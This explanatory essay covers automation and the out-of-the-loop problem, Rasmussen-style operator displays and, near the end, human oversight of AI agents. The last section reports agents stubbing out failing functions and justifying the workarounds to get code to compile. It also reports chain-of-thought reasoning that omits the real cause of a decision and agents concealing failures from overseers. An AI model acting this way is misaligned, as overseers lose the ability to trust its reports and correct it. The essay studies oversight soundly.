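Better displays and complete manuals might not be enough if people pay less attention to a process once they stop controlling it. Researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop problem, because the operator is no longer part of the loop of measuring, deciding and adjusting.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a computer program that applies an expert's rules. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. The level of control strongly affected people's awareness of the situation, and those with poorer awareness took longer to decide after the failure.

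Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people had changed from working things out to passively receiving information. This is a problem for Norman's account, because if passivity alone lowers awareness, an autopilot that gives more feedback will help a crew less than he hoped. Both explanations can be true, though, since a remark from a colleague also makes the listener think. The experiment used a laboratory navigation task, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a cockpit or control room.

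Automation saves pilots time that they could use to plan ahead, but they may not spend all of it on the flight. The Flight Safety Foundation reports this finding from a study by Casner and Schooler of what pilots in automated cockpits think about. In some earlier studies, pilots of automated aircraft could not always say where they were when asked.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), combined the results of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation did more of the work, or took over later steps such as choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, people performed better and had less to do as long as it worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and they tended to be less aware of the situation. These losses were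 most likely once automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them.

This boundary lies near the top of Rasmussen's decision ladder. The losses begin there even though a person could still diagnose the situation while the computer picks the action, presumably because people put less effort into a diagnosis they no longer need.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the expected trade-off when they tested licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Professional crews have training, procedures and each other to rely on, which laboratory volunteers usually lack. Effects are also harder to detect in a realistic simulator, where many other things vary and few operators are available. The laboratory results are therefore a good reason to expect trouble when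 highly automated systems fail, but they don't reliably predict how much trouble a trained crew will have.

Driving studies are consistent with the laboratory results. Strauch reviews simulator experiments in which another vehicle cut in front of the driver's car. Drivers of highly automated cars took longer to brake than drivers who controlled the car themselves. In one experiment, experience with the automation did not remove the delay.

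These experiments mostly measure what happens within minutes or hours, but skills can also fade over months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the system and 22.4% afterwards.

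The study covered 1,443 patients but was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. It also measured how doctors performed alone, not whether they notice when the AI misses something. Still, the result is consistent with Bainbridge's worry that people lose the skills they would need if the automation stopped.

Airline policy can make this worse. The airline in the San Francisco crash wanted its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Automation can also hide that someone never had the skill. Strauch describes a captain who had failed two flight tests before passing them and usually let the autopilot fly the difficult approaches. In 1994 he was approaching Columbus, Ohio, in cloud and light snow. The autopilot guided the aircraft accurately but did not control speed, and the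 captain let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

### Why designers keep building such systems

Norman explained that automated systems lack feedback because the automation works without it. A designer can build a device that holds an aircraft level without having it report anything to the crew, and in normal operation nobody misses the reports. The crew needs them only when something unexpected happens, and by then the designer is no longer there.

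Designers and operators also have different ideas of what a good system is. In *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation*, von Meier (2002) studied this at six electricity distribution companies, five in the United States and one in Germany. She conducted 56 interviews with 71 people while the companies were automating the switches that connect and disconnect power lines.

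She found that engineers tend to picture the network as separate components that behave according to their specifications, so they expect to predict the outcome if they know the rules and the starting conditions. Operators picture a physical whole that can always surprise them, and one described his network as a "live, undulating organism". They know that one transformer overheats more than another with the same rating. One operator mentioned that workers had installed a thinner piece of wire because they had run out of the proper size, a substitution that no computer database would show.

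Engineers and operators both want a safe, reliable and efficient network, but they look for different qualities in new equipment:

| Engineers tend to prefer | Operators tend to prefer | Operators' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stability | Problems develop slowly enough for someone to step in |
| More information | Transparency | Sorting out irrelevant data takes time and attention |
| Precision | Truthfulness | A precise number can still be wrong |
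| More control | Robustness | Every action is also a chance to make a mistake |

Before remote switching, operators telephoned a worker in the field, who drove to the switch and operated it. The new system let operators do this themselves from a computer in seconds. Engineers saw faster repairs and fewer working hours. Operators saw advantages too, but they no longer had a pause to think or a second person who might catch a mistake. One operator explained, "my fingers were faster than my mind," after mistakenly believing he had opened a switch.

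Operators also had to trust the screen to show whether a switch was open, and a repair crew's lives could depend on it. At one company, an operator still sent someone to the substation to work the switch three years after the remote system arrived. An operator who asks what happens if the switch closes while the screen shows it open is describing the kind of fault that the relief-valve light had at Three Mile Island, though an engineer might call the precaution old-fashioned. Von Meier argues that such disputes continue even when both sides have the same facts, because engineers accept an analysis as proof that equipment is safe, while operators want to have seen it work.

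Her study explains well why sensible engineers build systems that sensible operators distrust, but it can't show whether the engineers or the operators are right about a given switch. She chose the companies largely for convenience, evaluated the interviews without statistics, and did not rigorously compare how the automated networks performed. Operators may also be more likely to remember the times their intuition beat the computer than the times it didn't.

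Even an operator who wants to understand the engineer's view may find no record of it. Rasmussen and Goodstein reported that plants found it hard to recover the reasons for a design from their suppliers. A company may also know its reasons and decide that operators don't need them, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

Financial incentives favour automation that is hard to follow, because companies often buy automation to save labour, and the people it replaces may have been a source of feedback. In Norman's example, a flight engineer noticed the fuel leak, but newer airliners fly with two pilots and no flight engineer. In electricity distribution, fewer trips to the switches also mean fewer reports from people who have seen the equipment and might notice damage early.

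Training also costs money and brings in no revenue. Strauch argues that designers keep adding functions because the technology allows it, while companies have little reason to train people beyond what regulators require. A 2013 FAA review he cites found that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. People who learn on the job may also learn from a colleague who has misunderstood the system. This happened on the cruise ship, where the captain was learning the navigation system from an officer who knew less about it than he thought.

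After an accident, a company may blame the operators and conclude that it needs more automation. Von Meier warns that this can happen even when the accident confirms what operators had been saying. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) complained that about 15 years of research into human error had influenced industry and regulators remarkably little. They explained that companies have invested huge sums in existing systems and can't easily change them just because a researcher attributes an accident to the design.

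### Automation and the accident rate

One could reasonably object that these cases are exceptions and that automation has made flying much safer. Norman himself wrote that airline accident rates had fallen as automation spread. Strauch writes that in the United States, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in 1983, when Bainbridge published her paper. When he wrote in 2017, the country's two most recent fatal airline accidents were in 2009 and 2013, the latter in San Francisco. Major and fatal accidents are not quite the same category, but the improvement is large, and Strauch thinks it is probably not due to chance. He also reports declines in accidents at chemical refineries and nuclear power stations.

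This is a good argument against going back to manual control. It would be hard to justify giving up equipment that prevents many accidents because it contributes to a few. But the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from automation, since Strauch also credits more reliable hardware, better training and procedures, and closer oversight. Investigators also learn from each crash, so some of the improvement came from correcting automation that pilots could not follow.

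The accident figures also don't show that automation has to be hard to follow to be safe. Suppose that a fleet used to have 30 accidents in ten years. New automation prevents 25 of them but causes 3 others by confusing pilots, so the fleet now has 8. The automation is clearly worth having, but the 3 new accidents are still worth preventing. The drop from 30 to 8 doesn't show whether designers can prevent those 3 while still preventing the other 25.

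Some automatic equipment on modern airliners suggests that automated systems can, at least in part, tell operators what they need to know. It warns pilots when their path leads towards a mountain or another aircraft, early enough for them to avoid it, and displays nearby storms on a map. Strauch thinks this equipment has done much to reduce crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

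## How can a system be designed so that its operators can follow it?

Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted operators to have the designers' models of the plant instead of stored answers. Their 1987 paper describes how a computer could help operators use those models.

### Tools instead of answers

Suppose too little cooling water is reaching a vessel. One kind of computer aid that Rasmussen and Goodstein criticised would match the alarms to an entry in a stored table and might advise the operator to switch from pump B to pump C. Somebody wrote that entry years ago with a failed pump in mind. If a half-closed valve sets off the same alarms today, starting pump C won't help.

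Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted the computer to start from the measurements:

1. It checks whether the sensor readings agree with each other, with the known characteristics of the equipment and with basic physics, such as the properties of steam.
2. It calculates the balances of mass and energy.
3. It compares the actual state of each function with the normal one, using data from routine operation as a reference.
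4. It shows the operator which functions differ from normal.

This doesn't require a list of faults. In the example, the computer would show that the pump is running normally and that the pressure drops sharply at the valve, even if no one had anticipated a half-closed valve there. The computer would locate the disturbance, but the operator would still have to find the cause.

The screen presents these results as neutral facts. It might show that the vessel is getting 6 litres of water a second and needs 10, without recommending an action. Rasmussen and Goodstein pointed out that messages to operators can range from neutral information through advice and instructions to direct orders, and that the form of a message also indicates who is responsible for the decision. A neutral fact leaves the decision with the operator. Advice makes it less clear who is responsible, since an operator who ignores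 it and turns out to be wrong will have to justify that choice.

Operators can also compare a neutral fact with what they already know, for example that a repair crew was working near the valve this morning. But no display is completely neutral, because somebody has to choose which functions appear on the first screen and how far a reading may drift before the computer marks it as abnormal.

Operators set the priorities themselves, because these depend on company policy and on which equipment is available that day. For emergencies, Rasmussen and Goodstein suggested that operators first ask whether the plant should go into a safer state, such as standby or shutdown. Operators would then look for other equipment that could take over the disturbed function, and generally leave the search for the original fault until last.

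The computer can help with the second of these tasks by listing the ways the plant could still provide cooling and marking those that are out of service for maintenance. It can also offer procedures organized by function, such as "establish cooling", instead of by event, such as "small break in a steam pipe". An operator can then use the procedure without first diagnosing the event correctly.

The computer and the operator can also search for a fault in different ways. In *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems*, Goodstein (1985) wrote that expert fault-finders start with familiar symptoms and switch to a careful search when the symptoms seem unreliable. He thought a computer should instead start by searching the plant systematically and, when it can't narrow the fault down any further, ask the operator about recent repairs or other symptoms.

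Operators also need to know the reasons for the design. Rasmussen and Goodstein suggested collecting these with a computer program and making them available through a tutoring system. An operator wondering whether pump C could replace pump B could then find out that the designer chose B for its separate power supply. Goodstein expected this to become practical as engineers began to design plants on computers, because they could record the reason for a decision when they made it.

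All of this costs money. Rasmussen and Goodstein acknowledged that storing ready-made answers takes fewer resources. Someone has to model every function, connect the model to the sensors and update it whenever the plant changes. Operators also have to find the right display among many. Neither the 1985 report nor the 1987 paper estimates the cost, so it is hard to say when the investment would be worthwhile. It is probably most worthwhile in a large hazardous plant, where rare faults are expensive.

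### Displays for what, why and how

Operators still need a way to navigate so much information. Rasmussen and Lind (1981) argued in *Coping with complexity* that a plant's complexity depends on how closely one looks at it. Even a simple object looks complicated under a microscope. A control room with one indicator for every sensor always shows the plant in the finest detail that anyone might ever need.

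They wanted operators to choose the level of detail. For any part of the plant an operator is thinking about, three questions matter: what it is doing, why the plant needs it, and how the equipment does it. The answers come from three neighbouring levels of the abstraction hierarchy.

Rasmussen and Lind illustrated this with a conventional power station. At the top level, the station takes energy from fuel and passes it to the electricity grid and the surroundings. One level down, the operator sees how the air and gas system and the steam system carry that energy. Below that is the feedwater system, which supplies the steam system with water. If no feedwater is flowing, the steam system can't carry energy, even if nothing in it is broken.

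An operator who gets an early warning starts at the top and works down to the disturbed function, stopping once the display shows enough detail to choose an action. With conventional alarms, the operator has to infer the disturbed function from whatever pattern lights up. Rasmussen and Lind objected that designers can't prepare for every alarm pattern, because the number of possible patterns is virtually infinite, though they can list the plant's functions.

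Goodstein turned the three questions into five windows for each function. The table shows these windows applied to the cooling plant with the leaking tank.

| Window | What it shows | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the rest of the plant requires from this function | The vessel needs 10 litres of water a second |
| Process | What is flowing, and whether it is normal | Inflow, delivery and water level |
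| Control | What the automation is trying to do, and its limits | It is holding the level at 2.0 m and can admit up to 15 litres a second |
| Equipment | Which parts do the work, and their condition | The inlet valve, the pumps, and any pump under repair |
| Procedure | How to make a change, and whether each step worked | The steps for switching pumps, with a check after each |

Control rooms seldom had a purpose window. Goodstein thought designers assumed that operators would achieve the purposes by following the procedures. He considered the control window especially useful because operators can find a control system harder to understand than the process it controls.

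Rasmussen later worked with the engineer Kim Vicente on ecological interface design, a method of designing displays that make a system's constraints visible. A constraint is a relation that holds as long as the system works properly, such as the water balance of a tank. A designer using the method goes through roughly these steps:

1. Describe the system at each level of the abstraction hierarchy.
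2. Find the relations that should hold at each level.
3. Work out which measurements or calculations show whether they hold.
4. Draw each relation so that an operator can see when something violates it, without having to do the calculation.

### A display for the leaking tank

In the earlier example, an operator noticed the leak at minute 2 by subtracting the delivery from the inflow. A display can show this difference graphically. For example, it could draw the tank with a vertical bar on either side. The left bar shows the inflow and the right bar shows the delivery, on the same scale, and a line joins their tops.

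At minute 0 both bars are at 10 litres a second and the line is horizontal. By minute 2 the left bar has risen to 11 and the line tilts slightly. By minute 6 the left bar is at 13 and the tilt is obvious, although the water level hasn't changed. A mark at 15 on the left bar shows the most the controller can let in, so the operator can also see how much more it can add.

The line also tilts when the tank is simply filling up, so the display needs to take the changing level into account:

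*unexplained loss = inflow − delivery − (floor area × rate at which the level rises)*

A third bar could show the unexplained loss, which is the inflow minus the delivery and minus the rate at which the stored water increases. Suppose a sound tank with a floor of 5 m² takes in 12 litres a second and delivers 10. The level rises by 0.4 mm a second, which accounts for the other 2 litres, so the unexplained loss is zero. At minute 12 of the leak, the inflow is 15 litres a second, the delivery is 10, and the level is falling by 0.2 mm a second, so the stored water is decreasing by 1 litre a second. The unexplained loss is 15 − 10 + 1, or 6 litres a second, which is the size of the leak.

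An alarm designed for cracked welds might do the same job for this fault. But the third bar would also rise if someone left a drain open or connected a hose to the tank, even if the designer had thought of neither, because designing the bar only requires knowing that water doesn't disappear.

A water balance can't reveal every fault, though, because it doesn't show how much heat the water removes. Each litre absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for every degree it warms, so 10 litres a second warming by 20 °C remove 840 kilowatts. Suppose dirt builds up on the cooling surface and the same flow now warms by only 15 °C. The water bars still look normal, but the water removes only 630 kilowatts. If the reaction still produces 840, the other 210 heat the vessel.

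The operator therefore needs a second pair of bars to compare the heat the reaction produces with the heat the water removes. Rasmussen and Lind noted that sensors can measure the flows and levels in a mass balance directly, but a computer has to calculate the energy flows from other measurements.

Such displays depend on their sensors. If the inflow meter reads 1 litre a second too high, the third bar shows a leak that doesn't exist. The consistency checks that Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed could catch some of these errors. For example, the computer could compare the meter's reading with the position of the inlet valve. If the valve is open just far enough to let in 10 litres a second and the meter reads 11, either the meter is wrong or the supply pressure has risen. But this check needs another sensor, which can also fail.

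Rasmussen and Goodstein acknowledged that the computer needs the actual positions of valves and switches to help operators plan. If the misleading relief-valve signal at Three Mile Island had fed a display like this one, the computer would have drawn the valve as closed and might have reported an unexplained loss of water. That report could have helped operators, because it would have contradicted the drawing. But they could also have blamed the calculation, as people often do with a surprising reading, so operators need to be able to see the separate readings behind a calculated figure.

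Rasmussen and Lind warned that operators may have the added burden of evaluating the computer's processing if a display doesn't match how they understand the process and prefer to work.

### Trials at Risø and Halden

Rasmussen's group had started building computer displays well before these proposals. In *Experiments on data presentation to process operators in diagnostic tasks*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1972) describe an experimental console connected to DR 2, one of Risø's research reactors. Its screens could show five pictures at once. The existing control room continued to monitor and control the reactor.

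The console made it slightly harder to jump to conclusions. To get an exact reading, operators had to call up a picture of the whole subsystem and then point to the reading with a light pen. The group hoped this would counter the habits it had seen in the electronics technicians. The reactor's staff had not started using the console when the paper appeared.

By the 1980s the group was testing displays on a simulator called the Generic Nuclear Plant, a much simplified nuclear power station. Goodstein reports experiments on two versions of it, one at Risø and one at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The researchers introduced faults, and the participants had to identify the state of the plant from fifteen displays showing flows of mass and energy.

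The displays used symbols for functions such as transport and storage. The researchers made these symbols look nothing like pumps or valves, to discourage people from thinking about the equipment too early. Each screen also had a small map of all fifteen functions, on which a function blinked if it was not meeting its goals. Goodstein estimated that a full-sized plant might need about 60 such alarms, compared with thousands at the level of equipment.

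Most participants searched as the designers had intended, following the links from one disturbed function to the next. But their performance depended heavily on their technical background. Novices in particular often had trouble understanding the symbols, and many participants tended to "think physically" about what the screens showed.

These results are encouraging but don't show that the displays improved diagnosis. Goodstein called them preliminary, gave no scores, and made no comparison with a group using conventional displays. The simulator also had no automatic protection systems yet, so the experiments couldn't test whether the displays would help operators decide when to overrule one.

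The trouble with the symbols suggests that abstract displays should come with familiar ones. The group added diagrams of the equipment and linked them to the abstract displays, so an operator could select a function and see the parts involved light up, or select a part and see which functions used it directly. These links help because one part often serves several functions. Without them, an operator who diverts a pump to restore cooling may not notice that it was also maintaining pressure elsewhere.

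The researchers planned to train some people on functions and others on equipment, then give them different combinations of displays. This would separate the effects of the displays from those of the training.

### Automation that works as people do

Designers can also make the automation itself easier to follow. Goodrich and Boer (2003) tried this in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation* with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep its distance from the car ahead.

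They divided a driver's control of speed into three skills: holding a speed, following another car, and braking to avoid a collision. Drivers already know when to switch from one to another. If the cruise control holds the speed and follows other cars but leaves active braking to the driver, it reaches its limit when the driver would normally start to brake, so the driver doesn't have to learn a new limit.

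This only works if drivers really do have such a boundary, so Goodrich and Boer tried to find it. They used two measures:

- Time headway is the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. A driver going 20 metres a second, 30 metres behind another car, has a headway of 1.5 seconds.
- Time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the car ahead is going 15 metres a second, the gap closes at 5 metres a second and the cars would collide in 6 seconds.

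In a driving simulator, people drove at 20 metres a second with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed but takes no account of traffic. Another car cut in front of them at random intervals, and they had to decide whether to intervene. The researchers used moments without braking to estimate how quickly drivers will accept a gap closing, and the start of braking to estimate which headways they find too short. They then drew a boundary between situations where drivers braked and situations where they did not, and it classified more than 85% of the situations correctly.

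The researchers repeated the exercise on a test track with professional drivers in real cars. This time the boundary produced one false alarm and missed no braking. Both results make it plausible that drivers switch to braking at a fairly definite point. They are weaker evidence of how well the boundary would predict a new driver's behaviour, because the researchers fitted it to the same situations they used to assess it.

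The way the car slows down matters as well. Professional drivers first matched the speed of the car ahead and then settled at their preferred headway. Goodrich and Boer compared this with two simple controllers that worked from the difference between the actual and desired distance. In one trial, the controller braked hard although the gap was closing only slowly. In another, it braked, coasted and braked again. Drivers found both unacceptable. If even normal braking seems strange, a driver will struggle to notice when something is wrong.

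Goodrich and Boer found further support in Nilsson's 1995 simulator study of a cruise control with limited active braking. Its users expected too much of it, and most waited for a warning before they intervened. Nilsson found that lower alertness could not explain the collisions. This fits the idea that people have trouble recognising the limit of a system that does part of a skill, but the study did not directly compare the two designs.

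Restricting the automation also has a drawback. Suppose a car approaches stationary traffic at 20 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, the car travels 30 metres first. An automatic brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds would start after 6 metres, leaving 24 more metres to stop. These figures are invented, and Goodrich and Boer did not measure what is lost by leaving the braking to the driver.

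A manufacturer could avoid much of this drawback by adding a separate emergency brake. Goodrich and Boer treat collision-avoidance systems as a different kind of automation because they start by themselves, whereas a driver chooses to switch on cruise control. But a driver who knows the car has an emergency brake may wait for it to engage, much as the drivers in Nilsson's study waited for a warning.

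The approach also assumes that drivers are paying attention. Goodrich and Boer thought that having to steer helps keep drivers attentive, so their argument is weaker for a car that steers itself. The approach is hard to apply to tasks that people have never done by hand. Nearly every driver has learned when to brake, but no operator has a natural skill for adjusting a plant every two seconds from 200 measurements. For such tasks, designers have to make the limits visible in some other way, or give the whole task to the automation and take responsibility for it.

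### Errors that operators can see and undo

Operators who follow the automation well will still make mistakes, so Rasmussen also wanted systems to be error-tolerant, meaning that people can notice a mistake and correct it before it does serious harm. Rasmussen and Goodstein reported that the information operators need to carry out a procedure is typically not enough for them to discover or recover from an error they make in it. For example, an instruction to open valve 7 doesn't include what operators would see if they opened valve 8 by mistake. Goodstein's procedure window was meant to help by showing the result of each step.

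The 1972 console let operators check a change to an alarm limit before making it. The operator pointed at the limit with the light pen. The limit began to blink, and two lines appeared, one above it and one below. The operator then moved the lines to the new value, but the computer accepted the change only after the operator pressed a key marked "GO". An operator who had picked the wrong alarm or moved the limit too far could notice the mistake before pressing the key.

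Designers could treat the automation's own actions the same way. A controller about to switch pumps could show the change ten seconds beforehand and let the operator cancel it. This would work for a slow process with a spare pump, but not for an emergency shutdown, where ten seconds might matter and a mistaken cancellation could be disastrous. Actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing gas into the air, need interlocks or automatic protection instead.

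A system that tolerates errors can also make them harder to notice. If an operator leaves a drain open, the controller lets in more water, which hides the mistake just as it hid the leak. The designer therefore has to show the correction as well as the result, and in the tank display the rising inflow bar shows the correction.

Rasmussen and Goodstein expected operators to accept a computer more readily if the design was error-tolerant, because such a design would make clear where the operators' responsibility began and ended. They considered acceptance a serious problem because operators may stop believing any of the information in a system that mixes measurements with rules of thumb and other people's advice. The computer should therefore be able to explain how it reached a conclusion and why it intervened.

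### Remedies that create new work

A well-meant design can also give operators more to cope with. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the four standard remedies for human error (training, procedures, design and automation) regularly do this. They use "irony" for a solution that enlarges the problem it was supposed to solve. In their view, designers prepare for work as they imagine it, but the actual work always turns out differently, so people have to improvise. They add that remedies that try to suppress this improvisation remove what makes the system work.

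One design example comes from a study by Cook and Woods of new equipment for monitoring patients during heart operations. The anaesthetic teams needed to see rapid changes in blood pressure, but the equipment didn't show them in a convenient form. Before each operation, someone had to plug in the cables, label the channels, set the sensors to zero and open a particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to set it up again each time.

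Something similar could easily happen with the displays that Rasmussen's group proposed. An operator who needs the water level, the pump pressure and the repair list at once might find them in three different windows and end up copying numbers onto paper. The new display had already caused a new problem on the simulator, where novices struggled with its symbols.

Hollnagel and Dekker also remark in passing that modern machines are no longer intuitive, despite attempts such as ecological interface design. Few people could fly an airliner or run a nuclear power station without long training, but this would count against ecological interface design only if its purpose were to make training unnecessary. The Risø project concluded that people could learn to use its displays with suitable training and practice.

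The broader complaint is a good reason to distrust a design that nobody has tried in real work, but a weaker reason to prefer the old design, which also came from somebody's idea of the work. Hollnagel and Dekker illustrate how remedies can go wrong but don't measure how often they do more harm than good. The anaesthetists' new monitor, for example, may have been worth the trouble of setting up.

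In 1972 Rasmussen and Goodstein found a great discrepancy between the procedures operators used and the ones designers imagined "at their writing desks". Giving operators facts and models makes this discrepancy less harmful, because the designer no longer has to predict every action correctly. But the designer still has to predict which facts operators will need together, which is difficult without watching them work.

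Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way, and what is "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". A design team could ask this a few months after installing a display, when operators have had time to develop workarounds. If several operators have taped the same handwritten list to the edge of the screen, that information probably belongs on the display.

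## Can people follow what today's AI systems are doing?

The operators Rasmussen wrote about supervised equipment that followed rules chosen by engineers. Many people now supervise AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and code editors to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input between steps. Rasmussen's papers on industrial plants don't cover such systems, so applying his requirement to them is an extrapolation.

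### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

The engineer who gave a tank valve a ten-second delay could tell an operator why. Even if the company lost the record of the reason, another engineer could probably work it out from the design.

The AI model inside an agent, however, is trained. Engineers choose the training data and method, which adjusts a huge array of numbers until the model performs well, but they don't write the rules by which it handles a particular case. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, contrast this with nuclear power, where regulators certify that operators understand a system built on well-understood principles. They cite Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), who observed that designers don't write a model's behaviour into its program code, and that nobody can yet work it out by examining the code and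 the numbers.

If an agent deletes a file, its overseer may not be able to find out why, even from the company that trained the model. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted operators to have the designer's reasons, but those reasons may not exist for a trained model.

People can record the reasons for some parts of an agent, such as the instructions developers write for it and the ordinary software around the model that controls which files the agent can open and when it has to ask for permission. A reviewer can also check the code an agent produces line by line without knowing how the model arrived at it. People follow the work of human colleagues without any record of how their minds developed, by learning their habits, looking at their work and asking questions. An overseer can try to do the same with an agent, if there is time.

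### More output than people can read

Developers at software companies usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

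The company reached this goal after ten months, when it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Reviewing changed as well:

| Pull requests that received | Share at first | Share later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
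| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, understood it and found nothing wrong. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers had more and longer changes to read.

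The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that their measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The study can't show whether the AI reviewers did the job well, the earlier human reviews had not caught much, or the problems will only appear later.

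*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at open-source pull requests that a person had written with an AI. It found that 79% of those that were merged had no review or comment from anyone but their author. Some small projects may have had nobody else to review the code.

AI review may not solve the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of having so much code to review. The interviews suggested that people turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

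A single project produced much more code. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes doing this in 11 days with about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which copies of the AI model Claude wrote, reviewed and corrected code. Up to 64 copies worked at once. They translated 535,496 lines and at their peak wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Anthropic, individual developers there also moved ten code packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, within a month.

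The new version of Bun added about a million lines. Assuming, for illustration, that a careful reader takes 5 seconds per line, reading them all would take about 1,400 hours, or 175 working days. At peak speed, the lines written in one minute would take 108 minutes to read, so no one could have followed the work line by line as it happened.

The reviewer is short of time for a different reason than the plant operator, though. In a plant, the temperature keeps rising while the operator thinks, whereas a pull request can usually wait a week without hurting anyone. The reviewer is hurried because waiting slows development. Anthropic has predicted, in a report that Bodkin and colleagues quote, that human review will hold up AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company can therefore give its reviewers more time if it accepts slower progress.

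An agent that acts directly on the world leaves people less room to follow what it is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists deleted files and unauthorised payments among the risks. Designers can hold back such actions until a person approves them, much as nuclear designers give operators half an hour before they have to act. The pause is only useful if the person knows enough to decide.

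### What the overseer knows

Sumner supervised the process that produced the code, not each line of it. Before the work began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. He then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. While the workflows ran, he read their output, and when something went wrong he changed the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand.

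At one stage the agents had to get every part of the program to compile, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. They began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner instructed the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

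He could recognise the problem partly because he knew the program so well. He had written the first version of Bun himself, starting by translating a program by hand from one language to another. The former manual operators who supervised the first automated plants had similar hands-on experience. Someone who had only ever managed agents might not have known that the stand-ins were a bad sign.

People who learn with AI may not acquire this knowledge in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues report randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read code and find faults in it, all of which a reviewer needs. On average, it did not make them significantly more efficient. The experiments studied people learning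 something new, so they don't show how quickly an expert like Sumner would lose what he already knows.

Some people at AI companies report that they are losing track of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code now. Such quotations can't show how common the experience is, and people who feel in control have less reason to write about it.

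Agents often ask for permission before they act, but Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. To judge a request properly, an overseer has to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what it plans to do next. This information is scattered through long records that grow faster than most people can read. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers took shortcuts, assuming that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

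### Written reasoning as a view of a decision

Overseers might need to read less if they could see how an agent reached a decision. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

Suppose an agent removes a library from a company's program and writes in its reasoning that nothing uses the library. The overseer knows that the accounts department needs it once a year for a report, so he or she can read the reasoning and see where the agent went wrong. Bainbridge wanted operators to be able to do the same with a computer's decisions.

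The text a model writes can be part of how it reaches a decision, not only a commentary on it, because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next piece of text. For longer reasoning, many models have to write down intermediate results and continue from them, as a person does with long division on paper.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give five conditions for overseeing a model through this text:

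1. The model writes out its reasoning, and has to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text matches the calculation that actually produced the decision.
4. The person or program monitoring the text catches harmful behaviour in it.
5. The monitor does better with the text than by watching the model's actions alone.

A text that meets the third condition is called faithful. In the library example, the text would be unfaithful if the model had removed the library because of an outdated instruction in a file but gave a plausible justification instead. The overseer would then tell the agent about the yearly report and leave the outdated instruction in place, where it could cause another mistake.

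One way to test faithfulness is to add a cue to a question, such as a hint about which answer the user would prefer. If the cue changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how the model receives such cues. A good result in one test is therefore a poor guide to other situations. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents can conceal their failures from the people who oversee them.

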